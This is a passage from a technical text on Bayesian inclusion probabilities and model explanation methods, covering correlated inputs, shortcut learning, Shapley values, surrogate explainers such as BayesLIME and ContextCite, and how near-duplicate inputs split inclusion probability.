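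Correlated inputs weaken the condition that f be close to the true function, because two models can make similar predictions on the records but very different ones elsewhere. Suppose inputs x1 and x2 are standardized, and one model's score equals x1 while another's equals x2. The average squared difference between the scores is 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the inputs. For uncorrelated inputs this is 2, so a model that uses the wrong input makes very different predictions and an accuracy test will detect the error. At a correlation of 0.95 the difference is 0.10, so accuracy is weak evidence of which input the model uses.

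When the data don't determine which inputs a model relies on, the training method does. Chen and colleagues point out that the lasso, a form of regression that pushes coefficients to exactly 0, tends to pick a few inputs from a correlated group. The elastic net, a related method, spreads weight across the group. A lender could use both methods on the same labels and get two models for which question B has different answers.

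A model trained on a small sample also fits noise, so it can rely on an input that is irrelevant to the label. In the loan records, adding neighbourhood wealth to income raised R-squared by 0.0004. An input of pure noise would raise it by about 0.005 on average, so the coefficient of 0.07 on neighbourhood wealth may well be due to chance in those 100 records. The model still uses it to score applicants. Collecting more records would help the analyst discover that neighbourhood wealth is irrelevant to repayment, but it wouldn't change a model that the lender has already trained.

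### Two language models trained on the same labels

Researchers call an input a shortcut when it predicts the labels in the training data although the task does not require it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for shortcuts in models that decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The number of words the sentences share and the presence of "not" in the second both predict the label in the training data, although the answer doesn't logically depend on either.

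They had a language model propose such patterns, then used statistical tests on a sample of 5,000 examples to select ten that predicted the labels. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the full set of labels, three times each. To test how much a trained model relied on a pattern, they had GPT-4o rewrite sentences to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, then measured how far the model's probability for the pattern's label fell. The table gives four of the ten patterns. The odds ratio is the factor by which a pattern's presence multiplies the odds of its label.

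| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.49 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.05 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.01 | No | No |

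BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Removing the shared words lowered the probability of "follows" by 15 percentage points on average. The three patterns on which the models differed are a real case like that of the two lenders. BERT relied on them in all three training runs and RoBERTa in none, where RoBERTa's effects were under three percentage points and could have been zero. Ravuru and Srivastava did not compute inclusion probabilities, but any computed from these labels would be the same for both models.

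The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test for both models, but it occurs in only 1% of the contradictions, so the test may have had too few cases to detect an effect. Ravuru and Srivastava report an average fall of 7.4 points for it, about the same as for some patterns that passed. The failure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for their conclusion that a strong association doesn't guarantee reliance. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, six did not preserve the correct label. An edit also often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effects are upper limits for each pattern.

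Most of the patterns that predicted the labels also affected the models, so associations in the training data are a sensible place to start looking for the inputs a model relies on. The experiment didn't test patterns unrelated to the labels, so it is unclear how much better this is than choosing patterns at random.

### Shortcuts in X-ray models and numerical data

In medical imaging, the size of the effect also varies between models. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add a single finding, such as a lung mass, to chest X-rays that had none, then ran existing diagnostic models on the original and edited images. All the models changed their predictions for findings that the researchers had not added. Even in Ark+, the model with the least sign of shortcuts, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points.

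Two radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. But they also saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images for most of the requested findings, and in 92% when the researchers had asked for fluid in the lungs. Some of the higher predictions for an enlarged heart were therefore correct, but this can't easily explain why predictions of a hernia rose.

Shortcuts do not always separate question A from question B. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) trained a model to predict which of two optimisation programs would do better on a problem, using 59 numerical features of the problem. Both programs use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the values unevenly while keeping their order cannot change which program does better, but it does change many of the features. The model's R-squared fell from 0.85 on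 the original problems to 0.23 on the stretched ones, whereas a model restricted to features that stretching doesn't change scored 0.45 on both.

The stretchable features helped predict the winner in the original data. An analyst who averaged over those labels would probably have found high inclusion probabilities for some of them, and would have been right that the model used them. But the analyst could not have learned from the labels that these features were shortcuts, which Tanaka and colleagues discovered by changing the problems and running the model again.

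### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have written about the mismatch between questions A and B, mostly in work on Shapley values. Chen and colleagues argued that an explanation can be true to the model or true to the data, depending on its purpose, but the debate continued.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, replied that explanations should follow the model. The case rests partly on a formula for a linear model with two inputs, measured in standard deviations from their averages. If f = b1·x1 + b2·x2 and the inputs have correlation ρ, the observational Shapley value of x1 is

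b1·x1 + (ρ/2)(b2·x1 − b1·x2)

For the neighbourhood model, b1 is 0 and b2 can be set to 1, so the formula credits income with (ρ/2)·x1, or 0.475·x1. An applicant one standard deviation above average on both inputs gets a score of 1, and the formula credits 0.475 of it to income, even though the model doesn't use income. The interventional version credits the whole score to neighbourhood wealth. Rozenfeld shows that the observational value is the average of the values under two causal assumptions, that x1 drives x2 and that x2 drives x1, and objects that a correlation alone supports neither.

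*shapr* (2025), which describes software for the observational version, supports that version by repeating the objection about implausible combinations of inputs. Rozenfeld concedes that such combinations can be impossible, such as someone under 16 holding a driving licence, but treats this as a practical problem that better data or models could reduce. Chen and colleagues also see a use for the observational version in auditing. If a lender has removed a sensitive input but the model still relies on it indirectly through correlated inputs, observational values can reveal the link, though they note that a simple correlation analysis could too.

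Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, object to explaining the function alone. In one of their examples, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. An accurate model needs age to correct the blood pressure reading, so a standard explanation will list age as important even though it is unrelated to the disease. They call such an input a suppressor, and argue that doctors and auditors who see it listed as important will draw the wrong conclusion.

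Their simplest case has x1 = y − x2, where y is the outcome and x2 is independent of it. The best model adds the two inputs and recovers y exactly. Entering a different x2 while holding x1 fixed changes the output, so the model relies on x2. But changing x2 in the real world would also change x1, and the output would stay the same. Bayesian model averaging has the same problem. With 100 records and g = 100, the regression on both inputs fits perfectly, and x2 gets an inclusion probability of almost 1 even though x2 alone has no association with y.

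None of these positions supports treating label-based inclusion probabilities as facts about f. Computing either kind of Shapley value requires running the trained model. Bayesian model averaging on the training labels doesn't run it, so the resulting probabilities are less closely tied to the trained model than even the Shapley values that Chen and colleagues called true to the data.

### When the outcome is the object of study

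Many users of inclusion probabilities have no trained model to explain. Kowal (2021), in *Bayesian subset selection and variable importance for interpretable prediction and classification*, wanted to know which environmental, social and demographic factors predict children's educational outcomes. More than 200 different subsets of inputs predicted almost equally well, so it would be a mistake to answer that question by studying the inputs of one fitted model. *FADO* (2026) argues more generally that scientists often want to study the process that generated the data rather than a particular predictive model.

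The same goes for a lender deciding which information to collect for its next model. It wants to know what predicts repayment, and the labels contain that information. Even then, an inclusion probability doesn't show how a change in someone's income would affect repayment. *FADO* treats that as a separate, causal question and trains a network specifically for it.

The answer to question A also depends on which inputs are listed. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026) show this in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, using credit data from the scoring company FICO. When the share of a borrower's accounts that carry a balance was the only input, it was clearly important for predicting default. After they added other inputs, its importance was no longer distinguishable from zero. They therefore compute bounds that allow for inputs nobody recorded. An auditor asking question B doesn't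 have this problem, because a deployed model accepts a fixed list of inputs, and recording a new fact about borrowers doesn't change which of those inputs it uses.

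## Inclusion probabilities computed from the model's outputs

An auditor who can run the loan model f can compute inclusion probabilities without the lender's repayment records. The auditor enters pairs of values for income (x1) and neighbourhood wealth (x2), records the score the model returns for each pair, and fits the subset regressions to those scores. The formulas stay the same, with the scores in place of the repayment outcomes. The resulting inclusion probabilities depend on f, so they address question B (which inputs this trained model uses).

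A surrogate is a simple model fitted to another model's outputs. The best-known surrogate method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains one case at a time. According to *S-LIME* (2021), LIME draws points near the case, runs f on them, uses the lasso to select a fixed number of inputs, and fits a linear regression on those inputs. Another run draws different points and can select different inputs. Bayesian model averaging would instead weight every subset of inputs, so two inputs that are close alternatives would both get intermediate inclusion probabilities.

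The auditor also chooses the query points, so they can draw income and neighbourhood wealth independently. This removes the 0.95 correlation between the two from the data, although some of the resulting applicants will be unrealistic.

For the lender whose model scores applicants only on neighbourhood wealth, the repayment records gave inclusion probabilities of 0.98 for income and 0.11 for neighbourhood wealth. The same calculation on 100 queries to the model itself, with g = 100, gives 0.09 for income and almost 1 for neighbourhood wealth. This is a large improvement, but the 0.09 needs explaining because the model doesn't use income.

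### What a probability means when f has no noise

In a regression on repayment records, the error term covers everything that affects repayment but isn't among the inputs, such as illness or a lost job. A deterministic f has no such error, because its inputs fully determine the score. The surrogate differs from f only because it has the wrong shape, such as a flat plane when f is curved. The formulas still treat these differences as random noise with variance σ².

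Some researchers therefore don't use a posterior here. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Model Interpretability in Bayesian Framework* (2019) treats choosing a surrogate as a decision about how best to approximate a model. When that model isn't Bayesian, its procedure gives a single best value for each of the surrogate's parameters.

A posterior can still describe what the auditor doesn't know about f at points not yet queried. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026), which covers surrogates for computationally demanding engineering simulations, conditions the posterior on the runs already made and the chosen type of surrogate. Using the simulation directly removes the uncertainty about the surrogate's parameters. For the loan model, the best linear approximation is the plane the auditor would get from unlimited queries. An input's inclusion probability is then a degree of belief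 that its coefficient in this plane is non-zero.

The lender's model that uses only neighbourhood wealth shows where the 0.09 comes from. Its score equals x2, so the regression on x2 alone and the regression on both inputs each have an R-squared of exactly 1. Adding income can't improve the fit, and the only difference between their weights is the penalty for an extra input, √(1 + g). If all subsets are equally probable beforehand, the inclusion probability of income is

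1 / (1 + √(1 + g))

which is 0.09 at g = 100. With 10,000 queries and g = 10,000 it falls to 0.01. But if the auditor makes 10,000 queries and leaves g at 100, it stays at 0.09. Under the prior that makes subset sizes equally probable, it is 0.17 with g = 100. The remaining doubt about income therefore comes from the prior, and more queries reduce it only because the auditor has tied g to their number. An auditor who knew that f was linear could settle the matter with three queries, as long as they didn't lie on a line, because three such points determine a plane.

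A model can also depend slightly on an input that has a low inclusion probability. Suppose f = x2 + c·x1, the 100 query points have uncorrelated inputs with equal variances, and g = 100.

| Coefficient of income in f (c) | Inclusion probability of income |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 0.02 | 0.41 |
| 0.03 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | practically 1 |

The model uses income in every row except the first, and its outputs contain no noise. The 0.41 would be a calibrated answer to question B only if an auditor faced many models drawn from the prior, half of them using income, with normally distributed noise added to their outputs, and no lender trains models that way. The probabilities in the table are better read as measuring how clearly 100 queries reveal the coefficient under this prior. With 10,000 queries and g = 10,000, even a coefficient of 0.01 has an inclusion probability of practically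 1.

### When the surrogate has the wrong shape

More queries help in these examples because f is linear. Now suppose that the model, like the earlier example of two coins, codes each input as +1 (above the median) or −1 (below it) and returns their product. Moving either input across its median then always flips the score.

The auditor makes 1,000 queries, 250 for each combination of inputs. As with the coins, neither input predicts the score by itself, and R-squared is 0 for every linear surrogate. With g = 1,000, the Bayes factors against the empty subset are 0.032 for each input alone and 0.001 for both, which gives each input an inclusion probability of 0.03. With 100,000 queries and g = 100,000, this probability falls to 0.003, so the auditor becomes more certain of the false conclusion that the model relies on neither input.

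This example has only four distinct queries, so an auditor who looked at the four scores would know f completely. The regression treats the data as 1,000 independent observations because it cannot represent that repeated queries return the same answer.

Adding the product x1·x2 as a candidate term again solves the problem, and the product's inclusion probability is then practically 1. The separate terms for income and neighbourhood wealth still have inclusion probabilities of only 0.03 each. To find the probability that the surrogate uses income, the auditor must add up the posterior probabilities of all subsets in which income appears in any term. That sum is also practically 1 here, so an auditor who looked only at the term labelled "income" would wrongly conclude that the surrogate probably doesn't use income.

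An inclusion probability of 0.03 means little unless the auditor also measures how much the surrogate might be missing. Suppose a surrogate leaves out income and has an R-squared of 0.95 on a large set of new queries, with the inputs drawn independently. Then varying income while holding neighbourhood wealth fixed accounts for at most 5% of the variance of f across such queries. This is because the best prediction from neighbourhood wealth alone is the average score at each level of wealth, and the mean squared error of that prediction equals the variance due to income. For the product function, R-squared is 0, so the limit is 100% and the surrogate does not rule out a large effect of income.

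### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) developed the most direct Bayesian treatment of surrogates for single cases. The researchers noted that LIME can give contradictory explanations of the same case when the number of queries changes. For one defendant in the COMPAS data, their intervals overlapped after 100 queries, so it was unclear which input mattered most. After 2,000 queries, the intervals clearly ranked "female" first.

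Their method describes each query by a list z, in which 1 means that a feature of the case is present and 0 means that it is absent. It models the output of f as

y = φᵀz + ε, where ε is normal with mean 0 and variance σ²/π(z)

The coefficients φ are the explanation. The weight π(z) is larger for queries more like the original case, so the surrogate fits those more closely. The coefficients have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance σ², and σ² has a scaled inverse chi-squared prior, a standard choice for an unknown variance. The parameters of that prior are σ0², a guess at the error variance, and n0, the number of observations the guess counts as.

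After N queries, let Z be the table of queries, W a diagonal table of their weights, and I the identity matrix. Given σ², the posterior for the coefficients is normal, with

mean = (ZᵀWZ + I)⁻¹ZᵀWy and covariance = σ²(ZᵀWZ + I)⁻¹

These formulas are exact, so the method needs no random walk. BayesLIME uses LIME's weights, which decline with distance from the case being explained. BayesSHAP uses the weights from KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by weighted regression. With the same weights, the posterior means equal the original methods' coefficients, so the Bayesian versions add only estimates of uncertainty.

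Slack and colleagues prove that, as the number of queries grows without limit, the estimated coefficients converge on the "true feature importance" and their uncertainty goes to 0. The uncertainty of the error term instead converges to the bias of the linear surrogate, meaning the part of f near the case that no linear model can fit.

The proof assumes that the outputs equal a true linear function plus errors that average 0. For a fixed f, this can hold only if the "true" function is the best linear fit to f and the errors are the differences between f and that fit. For the product function, with inputs coded as +1 and −1 and all queries weighted equally, the 95% interval for each coefficient would be centred near 0, with a width of about ±0.06 after 1,000 queries and ±0.006 after 100,000. An auditor who read only the coefficients would conclude that neither input mattered. However, the estimated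 error variance would stay near 1, the entire variance of f, which would show that the surrogate had explained nothing.

They computed 95% intervals from 100 queries for random forests trained on COMPAS and German credit data and for two image classifiers, then counted how often the intervals contained the true coefficients.

| Data | BayesLIME coverage | BayesSHAP coverage |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 95.5% | 87.9% |
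| German credit | 96.9% | 89.6% |
| ImageNet photographs, four classes | 91.4% to 94.8% | 89.2% to 94.6% |
| MNIST handwritten digits, seven digits | 95.2% to 97.2% | 90.1% to 98.4% |

BayesLIME is close to the target throughout, and BayesSHAP falls short on some of the data. But the "true" coefficients in this test came from the best linear fit to 10,000 queries. The test therefore shows that intervals from 100 queries correctly predict the coefficients the same kind of surrogate would have with 10,000. It can't show whether the surrogate describes the model. BayesLIME's intervals would also pass on the product function, because they would contain the best linear coefficients, both 0, about 95% of the time.

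Strong priors can undermine even this limited calibration. Slack and colleagues varied the prior settings for one MNIST digit. A prior equivalent to 100 observations with almost no error reduced coverage to 72.2%. Priors that assumed large errors raised it to 100%, which means the intervals were too wide. With the weak priors they recommend, coverage was about 96%.

The error term also determines how many queries an explanation needs. The variance of a coefficient is roughly proportional to the surrogate's misfit divided by the number of queries, so halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many queries. For images of the digit 4, the paper's formula gave an estimate of between 200 and 20,000 further queries, depending on the image and the desired precision.

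Both methods give intervals for coefficients but not inclusion probabilities, because their prior has no spike at 0. A user who wants a shorter explanation can first select the top few features, as LIME does, and then compute intervals for those. These intervals are conditional on the selection, so they leave out the uncertainty about which features to select, which averaging over subsets would report.

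### Priors and query choice

Some methods make explanations more stable by giving more weight to the auditor's expectations. In *BayLIME* (2020), each posterior coefficient is a weighted average of a prior guess and the estimate from the queries, with the guess counting as a set number of extra queries. If the guess counts as 50 queries and the auditor makes 50 equally weighted ones, the result lies halfway between the guess and the data. Repeated runs will agree more closely, but partly because they all include the same guess. Good prior information about the model can make the explanation more accurate, but a guess based on what predicts repayment would pull the explanation toward those inputs, whether or not the model relies on them.

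Another approach is to choose more informative queries. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, kept BayesLIME's linear surrogate and changed how it selects query points. Their method, EAGLE, picks the candidate point with the largest value of

π(z) · zᵀVz, where V = (ZᵀWZ + I)⁻¹

The factor zᵀVz is large where uncertainty about the coefficients makes the prediction most uncertain, and π(z) keeps the queries near the case. Chugh and colleagues prove that, under this rule, the number of queries needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Their proof, like the one for BayesLIME, assumes that outputs follow a linear function plus noise.

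EAGLE usually made explanations more repeatable. On census data about income, the overlap between the top five features in different runs was 0.82 with EAGLE and 0.67 with BayesLIME, where 1 means identical sets. EAGLE had the highest overlap on four of six data sets and the second highest on the other two. It also needed 310 to 390 queries to shrink the posterior as much as BayesLIME did with 500.

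Neither result shows that the explanations are right. The matrix V contains the query points and their weights but none of the model's outputs, so the posterior narrows equally fast whether f is linear or a pure product. Given the same candidate points, EAGLE would choose the same queries for any f. Overlap between runs depends on the outputs, but a surrogate that made the same error in every run would still have perfect overlap.

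The trained model's uncertainty about its own prediction is another separate quantity. A loan model's prediction that an applicant will repay may be uncertain even when there is no doubt about which inputs the model uses. The two can still be related in practice. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found that explanations were less stable for cases where the model's predictions were less certain. They suggest using prediction uncertainty, which takes little compute to obtain, to decide which cases should get an explanation that takes more compute.

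### Removing sentences and image regions

The same approach works for inputs that have no numerical scale, because an auditor can remove part of a text or image and see how the output changes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains how LIME divides an image into regions of similar pixels and fits a linear model to the presence or absence of each region. The book warns that this local approximation can be very different from the network. Slack and colleagues used 20 regions per image, which gives about a million subsets, few enough that software could compute an exact average over all of them.

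*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) estimates which sentences in a prompt led a language model to its response. It removes random sets of sentences and computes the probability that the model would still give its original response. No new response is generated, so this probability is a deterministic function of which sentences remain. The method converts the probabilities to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit, and uses the lasso to fit a linear surrogate with one coefficient per sentence.

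The lasso works here because few sentences usually matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a sentence relevant if removing it changes the response's probability by at least a factor of two, and they found few relevant sentences even in long contexts. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 language model runs were enough to fit a surrogate covering 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects. On three question-answering and summarization data sets, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or outperformed rankings based on attention weights, gradients or text similarity. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

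*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that when there are many inputs, almost all uniformly sampled subsets contain about half of them. With 98 sentences, about 97% of the queries keep between 39 and 59 of them. The surrogate's coefficients therefore describe how the model behaves with about half of the context missing, which may not match its behaviour on the full prompt.

Suppose that two sentences state the same fact and the model gives its answer if at least one is present. A method that removes one sentence at a time from the full prompt finds no effect for either. A linear surrogate fitted to random halves of the prompt, where one sentence is often present without the other, gives each a coefficient of 0.5 and explains two thirds of the variance. With 100 queries and g = 100, both sentences would have inclusion probabilities of practically 1. These probabilities correctly indicate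 that the model's output depends on each sentence, but they are misleading for a user who wants to know whether deleting a single sentence would have changed the response.

### Interactions between words

Linear surrogates can also fail on ordinary language. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a review containing the phrase "never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately credit "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, although the positive meaning comes from their combination.

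SPEX uses a surrogate that can represent such combinations. Each word gets the value +1 or −1 depending on whether it is present, and the surrogate is a weighted sum of products of these values. The product function that the linear surrogate could not represent is a single term in this sum. With n words there are 2^n possible products, so SPEX depends on most of their weights being close to 0. It chooses which words to remove using a scheme adapted from error-correcting codes, so that the products with large weights can be identified from the outputs.

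Kang and colleagues measured R-squared on 10,000 new random removals for each text, and SPEX predicted the language model's output up to 20% better than methods that score words separately. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the most important three-sentence combination matched the three sentences that people had marked as necessary. SPEX also works on images. For a photograph of a dog playing with a basketball, it found that the regions showing the dog and the ball contributed more together than separately. Kang and colleagues warn that the method can fail when many combinations are important.

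SPEX needs many model runs because of the extra terms. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs fewer because it first fits a surrogate made of decision trees, then extracts the important products from it. The table gives the approximate number of model runs for one explanation with 100 inputs, except for LIME, whose figure is a typical range.

| Method | Source | What the surrogate represents | Model runs |
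|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one input at a time | | No surrogate | 101 |
| ContextCite | Cohen-Wang and colleagues | Separate effects | 32 to 256 |
| LIME | Mikriukov and colleagues | Separate effects | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| ProxySPEX | Butler and colleagues | Separate effects and products | 1,300 to 5,300 |
| SPEX | Butler and colleagues | Separate effects and products | 20,000 |

Butler and colleagues found that as they increased the number of runs, the accuracy of a linear surrogate levelled off while that of ProxySPEX kept improving. This plateau, measured on language and image models, is the permanent misfit described in the proposition about BayesLIME.

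Their results also suggest that pure products are unusual in practice. In 20 examples from sentiment analysis and image captioning, they removed one input at a time from each of the largest terms, and more than 80% of the resulting smaller combinations were also among the largest terms. So if "never" and "fails" matter together, at least one of them usually also has some effect by itself. A linear surrogate can detect that effect even if it gets the size or direction wrong, so it is better at listing the inputs involved than at describing how the model uses them.

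Other studies support simple surrogates for some purposes. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reports that linear surrogates often predict the effects of removals well. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the idea to a model's attention heads to look for those it uses for mathematics. A surrogate without interactions did about as well with 300 evaluations as ProxySPEX did with 500, although the researchers limited ProxySPEX to a small part of the network.

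Studies of whole sets of interactions also find that few are large. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the top 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduced a language model's output for every possible set of removed inputs. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern across several models and data sets. A prior with a spike at 0 is therefore a reasonable approximation. However, most of the remaining interactions are small rather than exactly 0, so excluding them means that their effects are negligible, not that the model ignores those words.

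### What averaging over subsets would add

Averaging would help most when the number of model runs is small. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite to conversations with a median of 77 sentences, using 64 runs for each explanation. At the median length, the regression has more coefficients than observations, so many sets of sentences can fit the outputs equally well. The lasso returns one small set without reporting the alternatives.

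Suppose an auditor makes 32 runs, and two sentences, A and B, happen to be both present or both absent in 24 of them. Among 98 sentences, chance alone would produce about 17 pairs that match at least this often. A explains 30% of the variance in the outputs by itself, B explains 25%, and together they explain 37%. If the auditor considers only these two sentences and sets g = 32, the inclusion probabilities are 0.83 for A and 0.54 for B. The auditor learns that A probably matters and that 32 runs are too few to tell whether B does. More runs would settle this, because chance matches between sentences weaken as the number of runs grows.

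This information requires no further runs of the language model. Once the auditor has recorded the 32 outputs, a random walk over subsets involves only small regressions, which take little compute by comparison. The walk can handle the roughly 3 × 10^29 subsets of 98 sentences as long as it moves freely among them.

Including interactions makes the search much harder, because 100 sentences form 4,950 pairs, each of which a candidate model could include as an additional term. *Deep Bayesian regression models* (2018) uses a random walk to estimate inclusion probabilities for features that are themselves functions of the inputs, such as products. A walk could begin with single sentences and try mainly pairs whose members are already in the model, as the findings of Butler and colleagues would suggest. It might then miss a pure product, because it would first have to add sentences that don't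 improve the fit on their own.

An auditor can test whether deleting a particular sentence changes a response without using a surrogate. Removing each of n sentences in turn takes n + 1 runs, including one with the full prompt, and gives exact answers rather than probabilities. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation with approximations such as testing groups of sentences first and using a smaller model in place of the original.

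Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, show that the number of runs doesn't have to grow with the length of the prompt. They object that surrogates come with no guarantee of accuracy for modern models and can fail when parts of the context interact. Their method fades inputs out gradually and uses derivatives of the output, so it requires access to the model's internals. It assumes the output is stable, which roughly means that interactions between inputs shrink quickly as they become more complex. Under that assumption, it estimates the effects of removing each input individually, all to within an error proportional to ε, with 99% probability, using a number of runs proportional to √(log(1/ε))/ε. They prove that no method with the same kind of access can reduce the number of runs by more than a constant factor. They have tried it only on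 a prompt with 12 passages and a small language model, where removing each passage in turn might have been faster. The 99% probability refers to the method's own random choices, so the guarantee requires no prior over which sentences the model uses.

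## What correlated inputs do to inclusion probabilities

If two sentences happen to be present or absent together in most of 32 runs, it is easy to separate their effects with more runs. Correlations in a lender's records are harder to remove because they come from the applicants' lives. Suppose the lender records income twice, once from payslips and once from a tax return. The two figures have a correlation of at least 0.99 and predict repayment about equally well. Bayesian model averaging then divides the evidence for income between them, so each figure gets a much lower inclusion probability than a single record of income would.

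### How near-copies share the weight

This example again uses 100 loan records, g = 100 and equal prior probability for every subset, with the two income figures as the only candidate inputs. Each figure alone gives an R-squared of 0.50. The second adds practically nothing to the first, so the two together also give 0.50. Each figure alone therefore has the same Bayes factor that income had before, 48.6 trillion. The subset with both fits no better, and the penalty for the extra input divides its Bayes factor by √101, or about 10.

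| Subset | Bayes factor against the empty subset | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither figure | 1 | about 0 |
| Payslip income alone | 48.6 trillion | 0.476 |
| Tax-return income alone | 48.6 trillion | 0.476 |
| Both | 4.84 trillion | 0.047 |

Each figure has an inclusion probability of 0.476 + 0.047, or about 0.52. The probability that both belong is 0.05, and the probability that at least one belongs is almost 1.

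The same reasoning works for any number of near-copies, k. Write a for 1/√(1 + g), the factor by which each extra input reduces a subset's weight, and F for the contribution of the fit, which is the same for every subset that contains at least one copy. A subset of j copies then has weight F·a^j. By the binomial theorem, the weights of all the non-empty subsets add up to F·[(1 + a)^k − 1]. The subsets that contain one particular copy consist of that copy plus any selection of the other k − 1, and their weights add up to F·a(1 + a)^(k−1). When F is in the trillions, the empty subset is negligible. Dividing the second total by the first gives the inclusion probability of each copy:

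a(1 + a)^(k−1) / [(1 + a)^k − 1]

| Number of near-copies | Inclusion probability of each, at g = 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | practically 1 |
| 2 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.09 |

In every row, the probability that at least one copy belongs is practically 1. As k grows, each copy's inclusion probability falls towards a/(1 + a), which is 0.09 at g = 100. An input that adds nothing to the fit also gets 0.09 under this prior. Someone who sees only that probability can't tell an irrelevant input from one of fifty copies of the most important one.

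Equal fit is an idealisation, and with enough records even small differences in fit matter. Suppose payslip income is the real predictor, with an R-squared of 0.50, and the tax-return figure predicts repayment only through its correlation ρ with the payslip figure. The natural logarithm of the odds in favour of payslip income is then typically about (n/2)·ln(2 − ρ²), where n is the number of records. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 100 records at a correlation of 0.95, 470 at 0.99 and 4,600 at 0.999, and no number of records can distinguish exact copies.

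### Why the median probability rule can drop the whole group

When two inputs are near-copies, both pass the median probability rule's threshold of 0.5, so the rule keeps one more input than the regression needs. With three near-copies, it drops them all if g is above about 1.6. If the lender had three records of income and no other inputs, the rule would select none of them and the model would predict the same repayment for everyone, although any one of the three would explain half of the variance.

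Barbieri and Berger gave a simpler example of this failure in the paper that introduced the rule, and credited the example to Merlise Clyde. The only candidates are the empty model and k models with one input each, and all the inputs are nearly perfectly correlated with one another and with the outcome. Each input then has an inclusion probability of about 1/k, so with three or more inputs the rule selects the empty model. The near-copy formula approaches the same 1/k as g grows, because a large g leaves almost no probability for subsets with more than one copy.

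They had not seen the problem in practice. In a standard data set with 13 observations and four inputs, some highly correlated, the rule picked the subset that predicted best out of the 16 possible, while the most probable subset predicted considerably worse.

Barbieri, Berger and colleagues (2021) later tested the rule more systematically in *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables*, using 6,025 combinations of correlations and sample sizes for two inputs. The rule chose the best single model in 98% of cases when the inputs had a correlation of 0.1 and in 75% when it was 0.9, where the most probable subset was best in only 71%. When either method failed, it nearly always chose too few inputs. The loss is small if the missing inputs were only mildly helpful, but Barbieri and colleagues warn that the rule can "fail badly" when good prediction requires one of a large group of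 correlated inputs.

### Exact copies and crowded priors

They also analysed exact copies of an input, or clones. The ordinary g-prior can't be used here because XᵀX has no inverse, so they used a generalised inverse. Adding more clones to a model that already has one then leaves its marginal likelihood unchanged. They proved that, if the other inputs are uncorrelated with the clones and with each other, the best single model for prediction should contain a clone if the probability that at least one belongs exceeds 0.5. The number of clones it contains doesn't matter.

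When the evidence is strong and all subsets are equally probable beforehand, their result implies an inclusion probability of 2^(k−1)/(2^k − 1) for each clone. That is 0.67 for two clones and just over 0.50 for ten, so the median probability rule keeps the whole group. They argue that near-copies behave the same way as the differences between them shrink to nothing. This is wrong, because if two inputs differ in even one record, a regression on both has two coefficients to estimate, and the g-prior penalizes each. Each of ten copies has an inclusion probability of 0.50 if they are identical but 0.15 if they differ by rounding errors, even though that difference would not matter to anyone using the data.

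Priors that treat the coefficients as independent make the marginal likelihood depend on how many copies of an input a model contains, although models that differ only in the number of copies are the same for practical purposes. This happens because only the sum of the copies' coefficients affects the predictions, and with j copies the prior variance of that sum is j times that of a single coefficient.

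Adding copies of an input also raises the prior probability that at least one of them belongs in the model. If every subset is equally probable, that probability is 1 − 2^(−10), or 0.999, for ten copies. This hardly matters when the evidence is strong. But suppose the inputs are irrelevant to the outcome and leave R-squared at 0. With 100 records and g = 100, a single irrelevant input gets a probability of 0.09. Ten near-copies of it get a combined probability of 0.61 that at least one belongs, and ten clones get 0.99. Ten irrelevant inputs that are unrelated to each other would also reach 0.61, but they are ten separate hypotheses, whereas the copies are one hypothesis counted ten times in the prior.

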